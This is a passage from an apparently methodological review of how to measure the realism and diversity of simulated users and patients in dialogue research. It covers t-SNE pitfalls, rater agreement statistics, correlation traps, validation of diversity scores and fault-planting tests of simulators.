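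GPT-4o-mini, told only to act as a human user, was 45.4 points out of 100 away from real users on feedback, largely because it praised the chatbot so often. Given only the feedback label of one message, the best possible classifier could tell real from simulated 73% of the time. UserLM, which was trained on real users' messages, had a distance of 6.7. This somewhat overstates its realism, because its training data and the reference dialogues overlap in source. GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona came closest to real users on emotion, at 2.1, but wrote 2,102 words per conversation against their 150, a contrast that a single realism score would average away.

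Realsim also checks whether simulators' behavior varies with the subject, as people's does. Real users express sadness more often when they write songs or poems than when they think up brand names. UserLM was the best match overall, but it failed to reproduce this variation.

Named features miss whatever nobody thought to list, so a classifier is a useful complement. Liu and colleagues still use embeddings to compare users' knowledge. They have a language model list what each user seems to know, then compare the lists by the cosine similarity of their MiniLM embeddings. These scores still need a baseline, and the embeddings may not distinguish knowing something from not knowing it.

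### Distances in a t-SNE plot

t-SNE is a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat page. For every pair of points, it computes how likely they are to be neighbours given their distance, and then arranges the points on the page so that the neighbour relations there match as closely as possible. Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025), in *MindEval*, used distances on such a page as a measure of realism. MindEval tests chatbots that offer therapy by having them talk to simulated patients. To validate these patients, ten psychologists played patients from written profiles, and the researchers took 432 of their turns. They had language models write the same turns under four sets of instructions, embedded everything, drew a t-SNE plot and averaged the distance on the page from generated to human turns.

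| Instructions to the simulated patient | GPT-5 Chat | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MindEval instructions | 40.48 | 41.47 | 41.33 |
| Without the rules on formatting | 41.62 | 39.38 | 40.35 |
| Only the rules on formatting | 48.53 | 84.41 | 76.35 |
| One sentence describing the role | 63.56 | 72.09 | 54.71 |

Pombal and colleagues conclude that their instructions bring the generated text closest to human text. But the version without formatting rules is closer for both Claude models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, which plays the patient in their main results. They give no distance between human turns, so readers can't tell whether 41 is close.

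The larger problem is that sharply separated and barely separated data can produce exactly the same t-SNE plot, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. This happens because adding the same amount to every squared distance between points doesn't change t-SNE's output. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos. One set of texts might have cosines of 0.99 within two groups and 0.90 between them, and another might have cosines of 0.09 and 0. The squared distances are then 0.02 and 0.20 in the first set and 1.82 and 2.00 in the second, a constant difference of 1.8. The plots are identical, although the texts in the first set are nearly interchangeable and those in the second are nearly unrelated.

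Conversely, Bergam and colleagues prove that two datasets whose distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage can produce completely different plots. In one experiment, adding a single point at the centre of the data made two clear clusters disappear from the plot. Each turn's position in MindEval's plot therefore depends on the other turns in it, including those from the deliberately poor instructions, and plotting the same texts with different ones could change the distances between them. Averaging over all pairs also brings back the generic-text problem.

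Veyret and colleagues also drew a t-SNE plot, and wrote that Qwen Instruct's conversations were indistinguishable from real ones in it. The plot used embeddings from mmBERT, but the same kind of model told the real and generated conversations apart 97.7% of the time.

A plot can still help a researcher decide which texts to read. Pombal and colleagues read turns from different parts of their plot and found that brief refusals came mostly from the psychologists, and that a model given only a one-sentence role sometimes began to speak as the therapist. To measure realism, they could compute a classifier test or a Fréchet distance on the original embeddings, using few enough dimensions for 432 turns, and compare the result with the same measure between two groups of psychologists. Others could also do this, since the human data is public.

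## Checking the metrics against human judgement

None of the scores described so far measures realism or diversity directly, so a researcher who wants to rely on one has to show that it agrees with human judgement. In a validation study, people rate a sample of dialogues and the researcher compares their ratings with the scores. Much of the study's value depends on decisions the researcher makes before the rating starts.

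### The question and the raters

"How realistic is this dialogue?" leaves each rater to choose a meaning. A researcher who wants to support a particular claim has to show the raters the material that the claim is about:

| Claim | What a rater sees | What the rater answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | one reply with the question before it | Could a patient have said this? |
| Personal fidelity | the reply and the patient's record | Would this patient have said this here? |
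| Population resemblance | two unlabelled batches of dialogues | Which batch is more like the patients you see? |
| Indistinguishability | one unlabelled dialogue | Did a person or a program play the patient? |
| Diversity of content | a set of replies to one question | How much do these differ in what they convey? |

Diversity is especially hard to ask raters about. In pilot tests for *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) found that people gave low diversity ratings to sets of responses that were varied but badly written. They had each rater judge the quality of one response first, then told the raters to ignore quality. They also asked each rater to write a response, to ensure that the rater had read the context. Raters struggled with sets of more than ten responses. Rating whole sets worked better than rating the similarity of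 every pair, which cost three times as much.

Raters asked to judge the wording of dialogue responses apparently still responded to their meaning. Tevet and Berant collected sets of responses in which the wording was always varied but the content was more varied in some sets than in others. Ratings of "form" should have been unrelated to how varied the content was, but their rank correlation with it was 0.56, compared with 0.67 for ratings of "content". It is therefore safer to build sets that differ in only one respect than to rely on instructing raters to separate content from form.

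Raters also need to be familiar with the kind of people being simulated. *Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) started from an existing patient simulator whose replies contained more diagnostic detail than patients usually give. After interviewing physicians, the researchers made it describe current symptoms vaguely. Well-spoken patients tended to diagnose themselves, and talkative ones hid missing details behind irrelevant talk. Physicians found the changed simulator more realistic. A rater without clinical experience might well prefer the original, because "My belly feels weird" can look like a failure to produce a symptom.

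The sample should include real dialogues, mixed in without labels. An average realism rating of 4.1 out of 5 for generated dialogues is excellent if the real ones average 4.2, but poor if they average 4.9. Raters who give real dialogues low scores have a mistaken idea of how patients talk, and the researcher needs to know this before trusting their other ratings.

Real and generated dialogues should also have similar lengths, since raters can otherwise tell them apart by length alone. The researcher can draw equal numbers from each length band, as with the similarity scores.

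### How far the raters agree

Two raters who guess will agree some of the time, so researchers usually correct for chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*DischargeSim* (2025) tests language models that explain discharge instructions to patients. A nurse and a physician compared two outputs in each of 49 cases and agreed in 85.7% of them. With chance agreement at about 50%, kappa is 0.715, which the paper describes as high.

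Kappa is unreliable when nearly every item gets the same label, so many researchers then use Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently. Won and colleagues had three annotators check 265 simulated replies against the patients' profiles. Two replies (0.75%) contradicted the profile, and AC1 was 0.98. If two annotators each flagged two replies but never the same one, they would still agree on 261 of the 265, and AC1 would again be 0.98, while kappa would be −0.01. When faults are rare, a high AC1 mainly reflects that rarity, and one or two cases can change kappa a lot. A study should therefore also report how many faults each annotator flagged and how many they had in common.

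Raters who agree about facts may still disagree about realism, because there is no profile to look it up in. That disagreement limits how well any score can do. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between dialogues. If the average rating has reliability R, a score that tracked realism perfectly would have a correlation of only √R with it. Suppose a single rater's marks have a reliability of 0.2. The average of k raters then has a reliability of

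R = 0.2k / (1 + 0.2(k − 1))

which is 0.43 for three raters and 0.71 for ten. The highest correlations a perfect score could expect are 0.65 and 0.85. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore close to the limit with three raters and well short of it with ten. Tevet and Berant tried different numbers and settled on ten ratings for each of 200 sets, the smallest numbers at which their results were stable.

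### Correlation at three levels

Researchers can compare scores with human ratings of single utterances, whole dialogues or systems. The level should match the intended use. A score used to flag bad replies has to correlate with ratings of individual replies, and a score used to choose between simulators has to rank them as people do.

Averaging over thousands of replies removes noise that dominates the score of a single reply, so a score can rank simulators well and still be useless for finding bad replies. A score can also rank each simulator's replies correctly but rank the simulators wrongly, because it marks down every reply from a wordy one. Computing the correlation within each simulator and averaging the results keeps such differences between simulators out of the utterance-level result.

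At the system level, a single bad system can produce an impressive correlation. Suppose a study compares five simulators:

| Simulator | Average human rating, 1 to 5 | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 0.86 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.88 |
| C | 3.9 | 0.87 |
| D | 4.2 | 0.85 |
| E | 1.5 | 0.60 |

The correlation between the metric and human judgement is 0.98 with E included and −0.80 without it, so reporting only the first figure would make the metric seem valid. The metric correctly identifies E as broken, but anyone who reads a page of E's output can see that. A researcher who used the metric to choose among A, B, C and D would pick B, which people ranked third of the four, and reject D, which people liked best.

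The rank correlation, which ignores how far behind E is, would have been a warning, because it is only 0.10 across all five simulators. The −0.80 doesn't show that the metric ranks good simulators backwards. With four systems and no true relationship, a correlation at least that strong in either direction turns up about one time in five, assuming roughly normal data, so the study has no useful evidence about A to D.

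A bootstrap interval shows this. The researcher draws five simulators at random from the five, allowing repeats, computes the correlation, and does this thousands of times. About a third of the draws leave out E. Some draws contain only two different simulators, which gives a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. The middle 95% of the results runs from −1 to 1, which covers every possible correlation.

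Rating more systems makes it easier to detect a correlation between the metric and human ratings. With ten systems, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and with 20 it has to exceed 0.44. The systems can be versions of one simulator with different models and instructions, but they should be about as close in quality as the systems the metric will later have to separate. For correlations over utterances, the bootstrap should draw whole dialogues, because replies from the same patient resemble one another and drawing them separately makes the confidence interval too narrow.

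### Length alone and a second encoder

A metric may agree with people only because both respond to length. Raters tend to find long patient turns unnatural, and the matched score usually falls as a simulated patient adds sentences. Suppose the metric has a correlation of 0.50 with the ratings, length has −0.60 with the ratings, and length has −0.80 with the metric. The partial correlation estimates what is left between metric and ratings among texts of equal length:

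(0.50 − (−0.60)(−0.80)) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.80²)) = 0.02 / 0.48 = 0.04

After controlling for length, almost none of the correlation between the metric and the ratings remains. In this case, a word count would predict the ratings better than the metric does, with almost no computation. The partial correlation formula assumes straight-line relationships, so a more careful check is to predict the ratings of unseen dialogues from length alone, then from length and the metric together, and compare the errors.

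Repeating the analysis with a second encoder requires no new ratings. It is necessary because changing the encoder can greatly alter the agreement with human ratings, as it did for the Fréchet distance. If a researcher tries several encoders and reports the best, the reported agreement is partly due to luck. Choosing the encoder on half of the dialogues and testing it on the other half avoids this.

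### Tests of diversity scores

Researchers have tested diversity scores against human judgement more thoroughly than realism scores for simulated patients. To avoid a circular comparison, Tevet and Berant built sets of responses whose diversity they controlled, then checked whether a score reflected that diversity.

In the temperature test, a language model wrote ten responses to each prompt. A higher temperature makes the model choose less likely words more often, so it should produce more diverse responses. In the content test, crowd workers wrote five responses that differed in content as much as possible. They then rephrased one of those responses five times, which gave a set with varied wording and a single meaning. The table shows rank correlations between each score and the intended diversity.

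| Score | Temperature, dialogue | Content, dialogue | Content, story endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct word sequences | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Sentence-BERT cosines | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Human raters | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Word counting was the best score on the temperature test but not on the content test. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes form. A researcher who had run only the temperature test would have chosen the wrong score for measuring differences in meaning.

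The correlations in the content test can't reach 1, because the intended diversity has only two values. A score without ties that separated the two kinds of set perfectly would get 0.87, so the raters were almost perfect on story endings. They did much worse on dialogue, where the best cut-off on their ratings sorted 81% of the sets correctly.

The Sentence-BERT score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs with its sign reversed, so it ranks sets of equal size exactly as mean pairwise distance does. Its result on the content test is therefore the best evidence for mean pairwise distance. Su and colleagues advise against using that measure, but they tested whether a collection of 10,000 texts covers more topics, while the content test checks whether five replies to one question are paraphrases of one another. Mean pairwise distance can be adequate for the small task and poor at the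 large one.

Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, reused the dialogue sets to test a score that doesn't use cosines. It uses a model that classifies whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. Contradictions between responses raise the score and entailments lower it. The best version reached 0.62 on the content test. This approach is attractive for patient interviews because "Yes, a bit" and "No, not really" contradict each other even when an encoder places them close together.

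Stasaski and Hearst also found that the 95% confidence intervals for their score, Sentence-BERT and the human raters overlapped. With 200 sets, a correlation of 0.59 has an interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.67. Tevet and Berant concluded that people are substantially better than any automatic score at detecting differences in content. The data on story endings support this well, but there is too little dialogue data to establish it for dialogue.

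These tests used models from around 2020. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) reports a newer test, on a task where a model gets a few concepts, such as a dog, a park and a couple, and writes sentences that relate them sensibly. Three language models wrote sets of four sentences. The researchers made some sets less diverse by replacing sentences with paraphrases, and spoiled others by shuffling words or asking for nonsense. GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted how often each of 12 scores matched GPT-4o's ratings on which of two sets was more diverse.

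| Data | Scores based on embeddings | Scores based on word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CommonGen | 72% to 81% | 48% to 74% |
| DimonGen | 67% to 68% | 59% to 62% |
| ComVE | 76% to 77% | 74% to 77% |

Embedding-based scores did clearly better than overlap scores on two datasets and about the same on the third. Much of their advantage came from the spoiled sets. On sets written by GPT-4-turbo, one overlap score agreed with GPT-4o 73.5% of the time when the sentences were sound and 27.6% when they were spoiled, while the average cosine agreed 72.3% of the time on sound sentences and 80.7% on spoiled ones. Differences among the embedding-based scores were often smaller than the margins of error, so the study gives little reason to prefer the Vendi score to a plain average cosine.

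Zhang and colleagues test the metrics against ratings from GPT-4o. When they first asked it to pick the more diverse of two sets, it picked the second 87% of the time, so they had it rate each set separately. Five people with linguistic training then judged 70 pairs of sound sets and agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time on average. They agreed only moderately with one another, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.45. Since the best metrics agree with GPT-4o about as often as people do, the study can't show which of those metrics comes closest to human judgement. The researchers also dropped pairs that GPT-4o had rated less than half a point apart, which leaves the easier comparisons.

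Nonsensical text still scored high on diversity when the metric used embeddings. The cosine-based diversity score averaged 26.8 for ordinary sets and 42.0 for nonsensical ones. Sets with randomly shuffled words scored 27.6, almost the same as the ordinary ones, although they clearly did not read like human sentences. A diversity score therefore needs a separate check of quality.

*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) returns to human ratings, using the sets of dialogue responses, story endings and completed phrases from the temperature test. Its score is the sum of the squared lengths of the links in the shortest network that connects all the texts in a set, divided by four. In one of the earlier sets of four patients, two say "I can't sleep" and two say "My knee hurts", with a cosine of 0 between the sentences. Two links have length 0 and the third has a squared length of 2, so the score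 is 0.5. In the other set, all four patients say different things, with a cosine of 1/3 between each pair. Each of the three links has a squared length of 4/3, so the score is 1. Centroid distance gives the two sets the same value.

Ba and colleagues tested PLDiv with five encoders and bootstrap intervals, and it consistently predicted the human ratings of dialogue responses and completed phrases well. It did less well on story endings, where 58.1% of the sets contained exact repeats. An exact copy adds a link of length 0 and leaves the score unchanged, but the raters marked sets down for repetition. PLDiv would give nine patients who say "No" and one who says "Only at night" the same score as one of each. That is a serious drawback for interviews in which the balance between common and rare answers matters. The evidence for dialogue is encouraging but narrow, because it comes from a 2019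 model's replies to Reddit comments, and those replies varied mostly in form.

### When two automatic scores disagree

Without human ratings, a disagreement between automatic scores is hard to resolve. In *When Metrics Disagree*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Llama 2 further on transcripts of real doctor-patient conversations to improve its answers to medical questions. Its score on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference texts, rose from 0.182 to 0.221. But over 20 cases, GPT-4's ratings of the original and retrained models did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.69), detail (p = 0.40) or helpfulness (p = 0.76).

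Training a model on doctors' transcripts makes its phrasing more like theirs, which raises its overlap with similar transcripts whether or not its advice improves. That would explain the result, but so would a real improvement too small to detect in 20 cases, or a judge biased toward a language model's usual style. Sun and colleagues lacked the resources for expert raters and recommend that medical experts evaluate the answers.

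*DischargeSim* compared a language-model judge with a nurse and a physician who had judged the same 49 cases. The judge agreed with the experts 79.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.591, somewhat below the experts' agreement with each other. With so few cases, these figures give only a rough idea of how much the judge can be trusted on that task. A similarity score could be checked against the experts' judgements on the same cases.

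### What raters miss

Human ratings are a better check on a metric than another automatic score, but raters make systematic mistakes. A rater who has met few people with depression may expect every turn to sound sad, and so prefer an exaggerated simulation to a real patient who makes jokes. A metric that agreed with such ratings would give higher scores to stereotyped dialogue. Expertise reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a therapist who knows how people talk in therapy may not know how they type to a chatbot. Raters' expectations can also change quickly. In the virtual patient Turing test, a short hint about how computers write changed the students' answers.

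Raters who see one dialogue at a time also can't judge the set as a whole. They can't notice that 40 of 44 simulated patients tell the same story, and in the customer simulator votes they missed differences that a classifier detected easily. Showing raters batches helps a little, but people find it hard to judge more than ten short responses together. Claims about thousands of dialogues should be based on tests that compare whole distributions, with raters used to explain the differences.

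Some faults are hard to see even in a direct comparison. Zhou and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users, then showed two raters pairs of conversations and asked which one contained the fault. The raters were right 56% of the time, with half credit for "unsure", and gave the same answer on 51% of the pairs. They were most accurate when the simulated user switched language (68%) or approved broken work (66%). When the simulated user gave all its requirements at the start, their accuracy was 50%, although they agreed on 70% of the pairs, perhaps because both often answered "unsure". High agreement therefore doesn't prove that raters can see what they are asked to judge.

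### Planting faults

In perturbation testing, researchers damage dialogue in a known way and check whether the score gets worse. Because they introduced the fault themselves, they know which conversation is faulty without needing raters, even if people would overlook the fault.

Zhou and colleagues started from real sessions in which people directed an AI agent to make something, such as a game or a web app. A language model turned each session into a profile of the user's goal, requirements and manner, and a simulated user then replayed the session with a new agent. The researchers ran a control replay with the profile intact and another with one fault, using the same opening request and agent for both. They introduced the fault by changing the simulator's instructions or limits instead of editing the text, so it could affect the whole conversation.

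They tried four existing sets of measures. The table shows which faults three of them caught, while the fourth, Sim2Real, caught none.

| Planted fault | Caught by |
|---|---|
| Pursues a different goal | VISTA |
| Drops the user's requirements | SWE-Together |
| Approves broken work | SimulatorArena |
| Stops early | SWE-Together |
| Writes in a different style | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
| Switches language | SimulatorArena, VISTA |
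| Helps the agent debug | all three |
| States all requirements at the start | all three |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | all three |
| Favours one agent | none |

A set of measures counted as detecting a fault if any one of them fell reliably, which is a generous rule. SimulatorArena detected the fault of approving broken work only because its rating of the user's writing style dropped slightly. Its interaction style rating and overall score both rose.

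None of the measures the study names in the four sets is an embedding cosine. SimulatorArena relies largely on a language model's ratings. VISTA scores consistency with the user's profile, knowledge and goal, and SWE-Together measures things like coverage of the user's requests and the number of corrections. Sim2Real uses an index of behaviour whose components the study doesn't describe. The results therefore don't show how well embedding similarity to real dialogue would match human judgement, but one example suggests it could miss important differences. A real user planned a video channel about alternate history, and in the replay the simulated user switched to internet mysteries. The replay still got full marks on VISTA's goal measure and SWE-Together's intent measure. The cosine between the two users' messages would probably have been fairly high too, because both users spent their turns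 choosing a channel name and asking for a logo.

Zhou and colleagues designed their own measures and chose the ten faults used to test them. The measures detected all ten, but some by small margins. For early stopping, the measure that worked on individual conversations scored the control higher in only 56% of pairs. A measure can also detect a fault on average but be a poor filter. When the researchers set a threshold that let through 5% of the replays with faults in goal, requirements, style, language or role, their best measure kept only 10% of the sound replays.

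Early stopping also exposed a weakness of the method. The control simulator talked for longer than real users do, so cutting its conversations short brought them closer to real ones and improved the researchers' population scores. Damaging a simulator that is already unrealistic can cancel one of its existing errors. Starting from real dialogues avoids this problem.

A researcher can test embedding scores on patient interviews in the same way, starting with held-out human replies:

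| Planted fault | Score that should get worse |
|---|---|
| Reverse the facts ("no fever" becomes "a fever") | matched score |
| Rewrite replies in formal, complete sentences | realism score with a style encoder |
| Give each patient another patient's answers | matched score |
| Replace half of the patients with copies of one patient | every diversity score |
| Replace every reply with one vague remark | every realism score |

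Each fault should be added to increasing shares of the interviews, for example 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%, and the score should get steadily worse. Ba and colleagues tested diversity scores this way by replacing up to 75% of 400 written instructions with close variants of the ones they kept. PLDiv tracked the remaining share of distinct instructions most closely. But they used an encoder to find the variants, so the test covers only repetition that an encoder can recognize. Variants written by people would also show whether the encoder misses paraphrases.

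The results of some of these tests are known in advance. Giving each patient another patient's replies leaves the full set of replies unchanged, so the pool score, centroid distance and mean pairwise distance over all replies stay the same. These metrics therefore can't support a claim that a simulator reproduces individual patients, however well they correlate with human ratings.
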